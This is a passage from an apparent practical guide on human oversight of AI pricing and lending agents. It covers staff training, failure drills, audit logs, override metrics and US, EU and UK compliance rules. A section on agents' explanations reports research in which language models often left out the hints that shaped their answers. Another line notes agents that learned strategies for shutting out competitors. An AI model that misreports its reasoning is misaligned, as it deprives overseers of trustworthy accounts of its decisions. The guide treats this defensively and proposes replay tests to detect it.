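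Some pricing errors, such as the £180 mixer offered for £80, closely resemble Knight's. The kitchen shop loses its own money, the problem shows up quickly in the sales data, and an automatic limit can stop it. The shop could adopt several of the trading rules almost unchanged, such as having a second person check each software update and letting only a named employee restart the agent after an automatic stop.

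Five-second alerts would be excessive for the shop, which would lose about £17 in five seconds at two sales a minute. Knight lost about $850,000 every five seconds on average.

Limits are harder to set for loans than for share trades. A share has a current market price, so a firm can block any order priced too far from it. A lender can cap how much its agent lends, but no market price shows whether the agent was right to refuse someone.

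The results of lending decisions also arrive late or never, so a real-time alert can't catch a bad decision. If the agent approves a bad loan, the lender may find out only after a year of missed payments. A wrongly refused borrower, like a wrongly rejected job applicant, never shows up in the results. An agent that unnecessarily refuses self-employed people might even seem to perform well, because fewer of its loans go unpaid.

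A lender could learn more by lending to a small random selection of the applicants its agent only just refused, excluding anyone who clearly could not afford the loan. Suppose it lends £1,000 each to 100 of them. If they repay about as often as other customers, the agent is probably too strict. The experiment would take a year or more, and some borrowers might be left with debts they cannot pay. Having an experienced employee reread refused applications is quicker and safer, but it shows only whether she agrees with the agent.

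Loss limits will not catch misleading prices or collusion, because both can be profitable. The EU regulation has separate rules for market manipulation, which can also be profitable. Firms must use software that scans all their orders and trades for suspicious patterns and produces alerts by the next trading day. Staff must be able to replay what happened, and they report suspicious cases to the compliance function, which may have to inform the authorities.

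This slower surveillance is a better model than the five-second alert for monitoring a shop's legal risks. Each morning, software could compare the previous day's "was" prices with the shop's price history and send any mismatch to someone whose bonus does not depend on sales. This check would not detect collusion.

Small businesses could not afford to follow the full set of rules. The EU regulation partly allows for this by adapting many duties to the "nature, scale and complexity" of the firm. A shop with five employees has no independent risk department, but the owner could check the pricing manager's limits every month and keep the only password for changing the price floor. If the owner also sets the prices, an outside accountant could do the monthly check.

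## What should staff be trained to do, and does training work?

Trading firms in the EU must give the people who supervise their algorithms training specific to their jobs. The law requires much less for most other uses of AI, and it has required even less since July 2026. A shop can meet this requirement with a morning course even if its manager still can't tell when the AI agent is wrong.

### What Article 4 requires

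Article 4 of the AI Act covers every business that provides or uses an AI system, including a shop whose staff only use a chatbot. The original version applied from 2 February 2025. It required firms to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" (European Commission, *Article 4* page). The requirement covered employees and anyone else who operates AI on the firm's behalf, such as contractors.

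Since 27 July 2026, firms have only had to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy". The new text, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), states that firms need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. They must still consider what each person already knows, how the firm will use the system and whom it will affect.

Suppose the kitchen shop trains its five employees for a morning, and one of them still can't explain what the pricing agent does. Under the old wording, a regulator could have asked whether his knowledge was sufficient. Under the new wording, the shop has probably complied, provided the course suited its staff and its agent. A shop that did nothing would have broken the rule under either wording.

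The practical change is smaller than it looks. The European Commission had already told firms in *AI Literacy*, a set of answers from May 2025, that they did not have to measure what employees know. The European Union explained in the amending regulation that a strict duty did not suit every kind of firm and added to the burden on smaller ones. The Commission must now publish practical examples of how to comply. The separate duty to have trained people oversee high-risk systems remains and will apply from December 2027.

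National market surveillance authorities have been able to enforce Article 4 of the EU AI Act since August 2026. Cabral (2025), on the EU Law Analysis blog, points out that the Act sets no fine for breaching Article 4. The European Commission has said that national laws could provide penalties, and that a penalty is more likely if poor training led to an incident. Anyone harmed may also be able to sue under national law.

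Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, takes a similar view. According to its *AI literacy* page, a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of a firm's duty of care, especially if someone is harmed. The regulator does not require a certificate, a standard course or an AI officer, but it recommends keeping a record of the training. A firm that skips training is therefore most likely to face consequences for it after something else has gone wrong.

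In Britain, the CMA advises firms to train staff in how competition law applies to algorithms, and to take "extreme care" when discussing pricing algorithms with rivals. For example, a pricing manager who casually mentions at a trade fair that her agent matches every price cut within a minute would be telling a competitor that cutting prices is pointless.

The CMA recommends using an experienced reviewer. The law firm Taylor Wessing thinks this person should know consumer law, and warns that neglecting such steps could increase both the risk of a breach and the size of a fine.

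### Awareness courses and competence

The European Commission has collected more than 40 examples of AI literacy programmes from businesses and public bodies. They include courses, workshops, awareness events and schemes in which colleagues teach each other (*Revamped repository of AI literacy practices*). The law firm Burges Salmon found that companies often offer online courses at several levels, and some separate technical from non-technical staff. The travel company Booking.com designed its programme for its legal and public affairs teams.

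The collection is a source of ideas, but not evidence that the courses work. According to the European Commission's *AI talent, skills and literacy* page, the Commission checks contributions only for transparency and reliability, and copying one doesn't guarantee that a firm complies with Article 4.

IKEA's contribution includes "Say Hej to AI", a 30-minute foundation course on key terms, ethics, prohibited uses and how to evaluate AI output critically (Retail Tech Innovation Hub, *Human centric Ikea nabs spot in European Commission's Repository of AI Literacy*, 2025). That is sensible training for thousands of shop workers who may use a chatbot. But a pricing manager could master the material and still not know how her own agent makes mistakes, for example by assuming there was no demand for a product in a week when it was out of stock.

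The European Commission said that a human in the loop needs skills suited to the system they use, and that asking staff to read the instructions may not be enough. The Bundesnetzagentur suggests training staff first in the basics of AI, then in the systems the firm uses, and then for their own roles. The ABBL's *AI in the financial sector*, a survey of Luxembourg's financial sector, reports that eight in ten respondents used AI at work but 66% had never had dedicated training. The largest group of respondents worked in risk, compliance and audit, where firms would look for people to challenge an agent's decisions.

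General courses may still do some good. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) found that AI literacy predicted how students relied on AI, though not how much. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, taught people about AI and how to prompt it before they worked with a chatbot on a ranking task. The chatbot then copied fewer of their wrong rankings, so its advice improved. But their mistakes still carried over into its answers and made their final results worse. Likewise, if a manager asks her agent "The rival must be having a sale, right?", it may just repeat her guess.

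### What each role has to learn

| Role | What to teach | A question that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Pricing staff | The agent's limits, the signs of a fault, and when and how to override or stop it | The agent cuts a kettle to its minimum price at 7 p.m. What do you check, and when do you stop it without asking anyone? |
| Compliance staff | Which information about rivals is sensitive, and what makes a price misleading | The vendor offers a forecast of local rivals' prices for next month. What do you ask before the shop uses it? |
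| Engineers | How to test a change, introduce it gradually and undo it | The new model passes all the old tests. What else do you try before it prices 4,000 products? |
| Executives | How much authority the agent has, what a failure could cost and how often supervisors catch errors | The manager reports no incidents this quarter. How do you know she would have noticed one? |

Pricing staff need a rule for when to stop the agent before investigating, since Knight Capital's engineers spent most of their 45 minutes looking for the cause. They also need to know when to leave the agent alone. The car-parts buyers did well when they had information the software lacked, so managers might learn to check whether they have information about a product that the agent can't get.

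Compliance staff should practise on real examples, such as a "was" price with the shop's price history beside it. In a dominant firm, they should also question prices that seem designed to drive a smaller rival out of business. Most will look for prices that are too high, but the CMA cites research in which agents built on language models learned strategies for shutting out competitors.

Engineers should test a new sentence in the prompt the same way they test new code. Executives should be able to name the person who would stop the agent if something went wrong overnight, but they don't need to understand the model.

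In a shop with five employees, one person will have several of these roles. The owner can learn the compliance and executive parts, as long as someone other than the pricing manager marks the pricing manager's tests.

### Practising on failures

The best-known evidence that training can improve supervision comes from small laboratory experiments in Berlin. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and suggested a repair. The students could check its work by clicking to see tank levels and gas flows, but they also had other tasks.

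The researchers told all the students that the aid might fail. For half of them, the aid also missed two out of ten faults during training. After each 20-minute unit, the experimenter told this half how well they had detected the faults. All the students then worked for 100 minutes, during which the aid missed two faults and finally made a false diagnosis.

| | Only warned about failures | Also experienced missed faults |
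|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the false diagnosis | About three quarters | About three quarters |

Experiencing missed faults during training made a large difference the first time the aid failed. By the second failure, the group without that experience had caught up, because they had learned the same lesson from the first. Training a shop's manager this way mainly protects the shop against the first serious failure, which may be the expensive one.

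The training did not make students less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. One in five of those who followed it did so after looking at all the information that disproved it. In an earlier experiment, Manzey, Bahner and Hüper showed trainees false diagnoses instead of missed faults. Those trainees later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not monitor the system more closely when the aid reported no fault. People learned to distrust the function they had seen fail, so a shop can't assume that practice with wrong prices will make staff better at spotting wrong refunds.

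The percentages are rough because each group had only about ten people. The students were also new to the system and took the test soon after training, so the experiment doesn't show how long the benefit lasts.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a broader 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, is more pessimistic. It concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Both findings can be true if practice on failures reduces particular errors without removing the tendency that causes them.

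Professional experience also reduces over-reliance on AI, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which established trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

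Pricing managers might do better. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four others, and the evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did a task from their real work. Many of the other participants were online workers with little reason to check anything. Still, the radiologists were experts at a familiar task, so a shop shouldn't count on its manager's experience to protect it.

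The order of training also matters. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people's first experiences with a system strongly shape how they use it later. New supervisors should therefore see the agent fail in their first week, before a month of good prices convinces them that it never fails.

### Warnings, responsibility and explanations

A specific warning costs much less than a simulation. In *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), people chose job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. Participants who were told about possible system errors checked the applicants' information more thoroughly, but those who were told about their own responsibility for the decision did not. People who checked more also tended to choose more suitable applicants, but this is a correlation, and the researchers don't report that the warning itself led to better choices.

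Accountability can still work. Kupfer and colleagues cite flight simulations in which people relied less blindly on automation when they were responsible for their overall performance or accuracy. Telling a manager in her job description that she is responsible may achieve little, but she has a reason to check the AI agent's work if she knows her boss will review ten of her decisions each month. In another flight simulation, crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone, so requiring a second signature is not a reliable remedy.

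Vendors often offer explanations as a remedy, but these can backfire. In a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, described in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, whether right or wrong. Decisions were no more accurate than when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that links to sources helped people both accept correct suggestions and reject incorrect ones. The shop's screen should therefore link to the rival's product page instead of just displaying "a competitor has reduced its price".

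The 2025 study *AI Knows Best?* compared tutors with online participants on decisions about teaching. When the AI gave a wrong answer without an explanation, tutors were wrong 66% of the time and online participants 75.5%, a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. The difference remained significant when the AI combined its reasoning with highlighting, but not when it added only its reasoning.

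The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistake if the correction took extra work. Participants with a favourable attitude to AI also corrected less. When staff fail to correct an AI because their screen is awkward to use, as the hotel managers' was, the failure can therefore be mistaken for a training problem.

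Training that only teaches suspicion would lead staff to reject good advice. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) found that people with high trust followed more bad advice (correlations of 0.50 to 0.78), while those with low trust rejected more good advice (−0.74 to −0.90). A supervisor needs to learn where the agent is reliable as well as where it isn't.

Staff can learn this only if they find out which of their decisions were right. Feedback alone has a mixed record. Zara's managers ignored their revenue scores until they could compare them with last year's. Planted errors are useful here because somebody knows the correct answer and can tell staff the same day. They also make failures more common, and *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites research in which people detected more failures when the system failed more often. Nobody seems to have published a trial of planted errors with pricing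 staff, so a shop that uses them should measure whether they help.

### A drill with a false competitor price

The kitchen shop buys a mixer for £180 and sells it for £240. Its main rival charges £239. To run the drill, the owner gives a test copy of the agent a false rival price of £129. The copy's proposals appear on the manager's usual screen, but the website ignores them, so customers don't see them. The copy proposes cutting the mixer to its minimum price of £198.

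In a good response, the manager notices that the mixer's price has dropped to its floor and opens the rival's website, where the price is still £239. She stops the agent from repricing the mixer and restores the price to £240. Then she looks for other products the agent priced using that rival's data and reports the fault to the vendor. The owner can plant a second false price from the same rival to see whether she finds it.

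The owner should base the time limit on the cost of delay. If the shop normally sells ten of these mixers an hour, it gives up £42 on each, or £7 a minute. An owner willing to give up £210 per mistake can allow her 30 minutes from when the false price arrives to restore the price to £240.

One drill shows whether the employee caught one error, which could be luck. So over four weeks, the owner plants 20 false prices among 180 genuine ones. Some of the genuine prices are steep cuts by rivals. The owner counts both the errors the employee misses and the good prices she stops. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends counting both in tests of AI use in general.

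To pass, the supervisor must stop at least 16 of the 20 planted false prices within 30 minutes, and no more than 9 of the 180 genuine ones. Someone who catches 90% of such errors would reach 16 in 96% of tests, and someone who catches only 60% would do so in about 5%. If the test had five planted errors and a pass mark of four, the weaker supervisor would pass a third of the time.

Suppose three people take the test:

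| | Manager | Deputy | Weekend supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| False prices stopped in time (of 20) | 17 | 20 | 11 |
| Typical time to stop | 12 minutes | 4 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Genuine prices wrongly stopped (of 180) | 4 | 63 | 2 |
| Result | Pass | Fail | Fail |

The deputy has the best detection rate and the fastest time, but she stops a third of the good prices. She probably pauses every large price cut without opening the rival's website, so she needs to practise checking it first. The weekend supervisor reacts quickly enough to the problems he sees, but he misses nearly half of them. Before retraining him, the owner should check whether he is also serving customers at the time, because training won't fix a lack of time.

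If all three miss the same kind of error, the shop should change the system instead. It could automatically hold any competitor price that falls by more than 40% in one step, which would have blocked the false £129. Later drills can use errors that this rule lets through, such as a rival's price £20 too low. Because the Berlin students learned so narrowly, the shop should also vary the type of failure in its drills and include false "was" prices and wrong refunds.

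Staff should know that drills happen, though not when. If the owner punishes people for low scores, they will learn to stop everything, as the deputy did. Repeating the test after three months would show how much staff have forgotten, and a major update to the agent is another good reason to repeat it.

### Keeping people able to price by hand

A supervisor can judge a price only if she has some idea what it should be, and she may lose that ability if the agent does all the pricing. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) traces this worry to Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in her 1983 article *Ironies of Automation* that automation increases the need for skilled human judgment. The agent handles the routine work, so people practise less but must still take over when something unusual happens.

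The same paper describes a Wharton study in which students who practised with generative AI did better during practice but 17% worse in an exam without it than students who had never used it. The students were learning a new skill, so the result is more relevant to new employees, who may never learn to set prices themselves, than to managers with years of pricing experience, who may get rusty. There is little direct evidence on how fast pricing skills fade.

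A shop can keep both supervisors in practice with a short monthly exercise. Each prices 40 products from the supplier's cost, recent sales and rivals' websites before seeing the agent's prices, which takes 40 minutes at a minute per product. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) lists deciding before seeing the AI's answer among the methods researchers have tried against over-reliance, so the exercise may also help them supervise more independently. They should then discuss the largest differences. The agent may be right about many of them, and the shop can settle a few by trying each price for a fortnight.

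New employees could spend their first month pricing a small range by hand. They will probably set some poor prices and lose the shop a little profit, but they will learn why a £50 kettle shouldn't be priced at £38.

The shop also needs to rehearse a longer failure of the agent. Staff can't price all 4,000 products by hand every day, since even at one minute each that would take 67 hours. But one person could price the 200 best-selling products in three hours and twenty minutes, and the rest can stay at their last approved price for a few days. Once or twice a year, the shop could switch the agent off for a morning to check whether staff still know where to find the suppliers' costs.

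For decisions about people, the equivalent is to work without the score. A recruiter could assess 20 applications a month before seeing the software's ratings. This keeps her in practice, and if she regularly likes candidates whom the software rates poorly, her employer has a reason to examine the software.

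## What records show a regulator that oversight is real?

A regulator can examine drills and careful reviews only if the business keeps records of them. Uber's fraud team may have investigated every driver thoroughly, but the company lost that point in Amsterdam because it could not show that the team had done so. The most useful records are made at the time of the decision, and an outsider can check them against other evidence. A log of what somebody did on a particular day is more useful than a policy, which shows only what the firm intended.

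### What American prosecutors ask

The US Justice Department has published some of the most detailed questions in its *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024). Prosecutors investigating a company for a crime consider how good its compliance programme was at the time of the offence and how good it is when they decide whether to bring charges. The guidance groups their questions under three headings: whether the programme is well designed, whether it has enough resources and authority, and whether it works in practice. The department expects less formality from small organisations.

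The September 2024 revision added questions about AI. Prosecutors may ask whether controls keep the technology to its intended purpose, how the company enforces accountability for it, and what "baseline of human decision-making" it uses to assess the AI. Many firms would struggle with the last question, but the kitchen shop could answer it with the results of its monthly exercise in pricing by hand. Prosecutors may also ask whether the company has much better technology for finding sales than for detecting risks, which would be an awkward question for a shop that checks an advanced pricing agent with a spreadsheet.

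A separate version for cartel cases, the Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs in Criminal Antitrust Investigations* (2024), names pricing software explicitly. The guidance leaves companies to choose their own evidence, but some suitable records are easy to suggest:

| What prosecutors may ask | A record that would help to answer |
|---|---|
| Did compliance staff help to assess the tool when the company deployed it? | A dated risk assessment that includes their objections |
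| How quickly can the company detect and correct a bad decision by AI? | An incident log with the times of the fault, the alert and the correction |
| Does anyone check price changes for possible price fixing? | A regular comparison of margins on products with one rival and with many |
| Does the company monitor AI decisions for antitrust violations? | Results of prompt tests, and notes on any suspicious pattern |
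| How does the company record who attended training? | A training register, and the name of the person who checks it |

*AI and Corporate Compliance* (Blikshteyn, Newman and Issar, March 2026) still treated the September 2024 guidance as current. On 3 December 2026 the department supplemented that guidance with a nine-page memo on AI, which the US government now officially calls "Super Intelligence". Despite the name, the definition is broad enough to cover many ordinary business tools.

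*DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026) reports that, under a Department of Justice memo, prosecutors should examine whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what people and the system did. They may ask whether independent staff can reconstruct an agent's actions across several systems and outside companies, and whether the company can preserve evidence once an investigation begins. The memo creates no new legal duty and does not prescribe how to keep records. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports the memo's warning that instructions to "follow the law" do not by themselves show that controls work. In the Department of Justice's (2026) announcement of the memo, an official urged companies to limit agents' authority, monitor the agents in real time and welcome independent testing.

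The memo also mentions zero data retention, an arrangement in which the company that runs the model does not store prompts and answers. A business may choose this for good privacy reasons. Prosecutors should ask whether the choice was reasonable given the risks, and whether the business kept other evidence. The kitchen shop can easily store its own copy of what the agent received and answered about shelf prices, since this contains little or no personal data. Copies of refund conversations need stricter limits on who may read them and how long the shop keeps them.

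### Logs and assessments the law requires

No AI law in the EU or the UK requires a shop to log its ordinary retail prices. The duties these laws impose mostly concern decisions about individuals.

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The log must help people identify risks and monitor the system, but the Act lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification. A lender's log could therefore satisfy Article 12 without showing how long a loan officer spent on a file.

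Under Article 26(5), the deployer must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If the deployer has reason to think the system poses a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also report serious incidents immediately. In Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended Act, serious incidents include breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, so a hiring agent that discriminates could cause one without physically harming anyone.

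Article 26(6) of the EU AI Act requires deployers to keep the logs they control for an appropriate period of at least six months. Six months is short for lending, where mistakes come to light late. A lender that deletes its logs after seven months might comply with the Act and still be unable to explain a loan decision. But data protection law forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary, so the lender should write down why it needs to keep the logs for, say, two years.

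Article 27 requires some organizations to write a fundamental rights impact assessment before they start using a system. The rule covers public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and businesses that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer that ranks job applicants does not need one. The assessment describes who could be harmed, how people will oversee the system and what the organization will do if something goes wrong. The organization must notify the authority of the results.

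But the employer will usually need a data protection impact assessment. The GDPR and its British version already require one when a use of personal data is likely to pose a high risk, such as when software evaluates people extensively and the results lead to significant decisions about them. The assessment explains why the firm needs the data, what the risks are and how it will reduce them. A firm does not need one for an agent that sets the same shelf price for everyone without using personal data.

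California has required businesses covered by its privacy law to conduct risk assessments since 1 January 2026, including when they use automated technology for significant decisions. They have until 31 December 2027 to assess uses that began before 2026. Each assessment must identify the people who approved it. The business must review it at least every three years, update it within 45 days of a material change, and hand it over within 30 days if the privacy agency or the attorney general asks.

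| Record | Minimum retention period |
|---|---|
| Logs of a high-risk system, EU | Six months, from 2 December 2027 |
| Provider's technical documentation for a high-risk system, EU | Ten years after the system goes on the market |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment, EU | No fixed period, but the firm must keep it up to date |
| Data protection impact assessment, EU and UK | No fixed period, but the firm must review it when the risk changes |
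| Privacy risk assessment, California | Five years, or as long as the use continues if that is longer |
| Data from automated hiring tools, California | Four years |
| Consumer credit applications, US | 25 months after the lender notifies the applicant of its decision |
| Ordinary price changes, EU and UK | None in AI law |

An impact assessment shows that a firm considered the risks in advance, but not that the promised supervision took place. If an employer states in its assessment that a trained recruiter considers every rejection, and the log shows that she spent four seconds on each, the employer's own records would show that it broke that promise.

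### A log entry for one price change

An audit log is a time-stamped record of what an agent saw and did, and of what its supervisors did. The kitchen shop's entry for a £50 kettle might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time and product | 3 November 2026, 09:02:14; kettle K-118 |
| Inputs | Cost £34 (supplier invoice, 12 October); 410 in stock; 300 sold last week; rival's price £42 (saved copy of web page, 09:01) |
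| Versions | Vendor's model 4.2; shop's prompt 17, unchanged since 20 October |
| Limits in force | Minimum £37.40, maximum £60; a person must approve any change worth over £500 a week |
| Agent's action | Proposed a cut from £50 to £41.50, worth £2,550 a week at current sales; held for approval |
| Agent's stated reason | "Match competitor discount to protect volume" |
| Reviewer | Pricing manager, from her own account |
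| Review | Opened 09:10:05, closed 09:12:45; she opened the rival's page and the sales history |
| Decision and reason | Rejected; the £42 kettle is a smaller model |
| Result | Price stayed at £50; 44 sold that day, against a usual 43 |
| Follow-up | Product match corrected at 09:30; no similar errors among 60 other matches |

With this entry, an outsider can check the manager's reason against the saved web page. The shop should keep a copy of the page because the rival may change it within the hour. The version numbers matter just as much, because if the shop later finds a fault in prompt 17, they let it list every price that prompt affected.

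The result is weaker evidence. Selling 44 kettles does not prove that £50 was the best price, because nobody knows how many would have sold at £41.50.

No one would review most of the agent's 40,000 daily price changes, and the log should record that instead of naming whoever was on duty. If each entry with its inputs takes 20 kilobytes, a year of entries takes about 292 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard disk. The shop might keep them for six years, the usual time limit for contract claims in England. The log should be stored where neither the agent nor the manager can edit it to hide a mistake.

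### Why the agent's own explanation is weak evidence

The agent's stated reason is the easiest part of the entry to read but deserves the least trust, because it may not describe what determined the price.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues tested whether a model's written reasoning shows what influenced its answer. They added hints about the answer to test questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. These are old models, and newer ones may disclose such influences more often, but a shop cannot assume that its own agent does.

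An agent's written reasoning can influence its prices, as it did in Fish and colleagues' experiment. The shop should therefore keep the explanation as a clue, label it as the agent's own account, and test it if the decision matters.

The shop can check the agent's stated reason by replaying the decision with one input changed. The owner runs the kettle case 20 times with the rival's £42 price and 20 times without it, since a language model may answer differently each time. If the agent mostly proposes about £41.50 with the rival's price and about £50 without it, that price probably caused the cut. If it proposes £41.50 either way, the stated reason, "match competitor discount", was not the real one. The test needs the stored inputs and the same version of the model, so the shop should run it soon after an incident, before the vendor retires that version.

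People also explain their decisions afterward in ways that are neater than their actual reasoning, so the record of which pages the manager opened is a useful check on her explanation too.

### Figures that can reveal a rubber stamp

A low override rate, meaning that a reviewer rejects or changes few decisions, may reflect a careless reviewer or an accurate agent. Suppose three reviewers at different shops each check 1,000 proposed prices in a month, and each shop also runs a separate test with 20 planted errors.

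| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real errors among the 1,000 prices | 10 | 50 | 20 |
| Real errors caught | 9 | 5 | 6 |
| Good prices wrongly rejected | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| **Override rate** | **1%** | **1%** | **1%** |
| Typical review time | 30 seconds | 3 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Planted errors caught, of 20 | 18 | 2 | 6 |
| Real errors that reach customers | 1 | 45 | 14 |

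All three reviewers have the same override rate, but reviewer B lets through 45 times as many errors as reviewer A. Reviewer B's review time shows that she isn't checking properly, since nobody can compare a price with a rival's website in three seconds. Reviewer C takes longer than A and still misses most errors. Perhaps her screen lacks the information she needs, or she opens each case and answers emails while the review is being timed.

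Average review times can also hide approvals given without real review. If a reviewer spends three seconds on nine cases out of ten and four and a half minutes on the tenth, her average is about 30 seconds, the same as a careful colleague's. A regulator would learn more from the share of reviews that were too short for anyone to read the case.

In practice a shop does not know how many real errors there were, but it can make an estimate:

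real errors ≈ real errors caught ÷ share of planted errors caught

Someone first has to recheck the ten overrides to find out which were right. Reviewer B caught 5 real errors and 10% of the planted ones, so the estimate is 5 ÷ 0.10, or 50 real errors, of which 45 reached customers. This assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones, and it is very rough when the test is small. A reviewer who catches 2 of 20 planted errors could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 1% to 32%, so the real number of errors could be 16 or 400. If the shop plants 100 errors over several months and she catches ten, the range narrows to between about 28 and 100 real errors a month. Even at 28, she would miss most of them.

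A falling override rate is just as ambiguous, because the agent may have improved or the manager may have stopped checking its decisions. If she still catches 18 out of 20 planted errors, improvement is the more likely explanation.

### Training registers and board reports

A training register with names, dates and signatures proves only that staff attended. American prosecutors may also ask how the company measured what employees learned, what it did about those who failed a test, and whether the training changed their behaviour. The register should also record each person's role, the version of the agent they trained on, their test results and any retraining. A record that the weekend supervisor failed in March and passed in April after more practice is better evidence than a column of perfect scores.

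The training register should match the audit log. If the register shows that an employee failed his training and the log shows that he supervised the agent alone on the next two weekends, the shop let him do so knowing that he was not ready.

Prosecutors may also ask what information the board examined. A quarterly report needs more than "no incidents". One page could give the number of automated decisions, the share of planted errors caught, the longest time it took to stop a fault, and customer complaints. The minutes should show what the directors did next. One question in the Department of Justice's antitrust guidance is whether the company ever refused compliance staff the resources they asked for, and on what grounds. If the board refused the manager's request for a second reviewer, the minutes should give its reasons.

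### What audits and certificates leave out

The shop can audit its own records cheaply by asking someone who does not work with the agent, such as its accountant, to pick ten price changes from last month and reconstruct each one from the log. If the accountant can't tell which prompt was in force or who approved a price, a regulator won't be able to either.

A professional auditor adds independence and technical skill but examines only what the client asks. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to obtain an independent bias audit before they use certain hiring software, and to publish a summary. The audit compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. It doesn't test whether recruiters examine the software's output. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found only 18 published audits. Employers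 largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, so the researchers could not tell how many of the others had broken it.

Before certifying an organisation under ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, an outside body examines its policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and a sample of its records. The certificate normally lasts three years, with yearly follow-up audits. A buyer should read the certificate's scope first, because it may cover only one of the vendor's offices or a different product from the one being bought. The buyer can also ask for the statement of applicability, which lists the controls the vendor has adopted and explains any it has left out.

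The certificate does not show how many errors a reviewer catches, whether last month's prices were lawful, or whether the organisation complies with the AI Act. A vendor's certificate also does not show how well the shop itself supervises. It can reduce the number of questions a buyer needs to ask about the vendor's procedures, but a bank with a certificate and no test results would have trouble showing that its loan officers notice bad refusals.

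### Can a regulator test the agent itself?

Regulators can look beyond a company's records. In Britain, the CMA could gain the power to ask companies to demonstrate their algorithms, according to Osborne Clarke's *CMA trains crosshairs on pricing algorithms and AI agents in the UK* (2026). It might then ask the kitchen shop to show how its agent responds when a rival cuts a price by £5. The CMA can already study public prices, and the law firm TLT's *CMA focus on AI, collusion and competition law* notes that the regulator has stressed its growing technical capabilities.

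Under the AI Act, market surveillance authorities will be able to examine a provider's documentation for a high-risk system and the data used to develop it. They will be able to demand the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. Britain's data protection regulator can inspect an organisation's premises and equipment and see how it handles personal data.

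A demonstration shows how the agent behaves today. If customers complain about prices from March and the vendor has updated the model three times since, the current version may behave differently from the one that set those prices. The shop then has to rely on its log, its old prompts and the results of the tests it ran at the time.

### Do good records reduce the penalty?

Records can show a regulator that oversight is real, although usually because they help a company find and report a problem early. According to the December 2026 memo, prosecutors may credit a sensible programme even if it failed to prevent misconduct, and early detection that leads to self-reporting counts strongly in its favour.

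Paul Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* describes a wider policy from March 2026. The department will decline to prosecute a company that voluntarily reports a crime, cooperates fully and puts things right, unless there are aggravating circumstances. A company that narrowly misses these conditions can get a fine 50% to 75% below the bottom of the fine range. Putting things right includes keeping business records. The policy excludes certain antitrust violations, but the Antitrust Division has its own leniency policy, under which a company that confesses to a cartel can avoid prosecution.

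In cartel cases that reach sentencing, an effective compliance programme takes three points off a company's "culpability score", which determines the range of multipliers the court applies to a base fine. If a company fixed prices on $10 million of sales, the base fine is normally a fifth of that, or $2 million. At the starting score of five, the fine would be between $2 million and $4 million. With three points off, it would be between $1.5 million and $1.6 million. The lower figure reflects the sentencing guidelines' minimum multiplier of 0.75 for antitrust offences.

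Few companies are likely to qualify. A company cannot get the credit if it unreasonably delayed reporting the offence. Courts also presume that a programme was ineffective if someone with authority to set prices took part in the offence, condoned it or deliberately ignored it, as often happens in price-fixing cases. To rebut this, the company must show, among other things, that its programme detected the offence before outsiders did or were likely to.

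The reward is smaller in British competition cases, where the CMA's penalty guidance allows a reduction in the fine, usually of up to 10%, for adequate steps to comply with the law. Data protection authorities must consider a firm's safeguards when they set a fine, but no fixed discount applies.

The same records can also count against the owner. If the log shows that the manager reported a false "was £80" label three times and the owner left it up because the pans were selling, it proves that the owner knew the label was false. If he kept fewer records to protect himself, he would also lose the evidence of every mistake the shop caught and corrected. Deleting records after an investigation had begun could be a crime.

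## How have courts treated human oversight?

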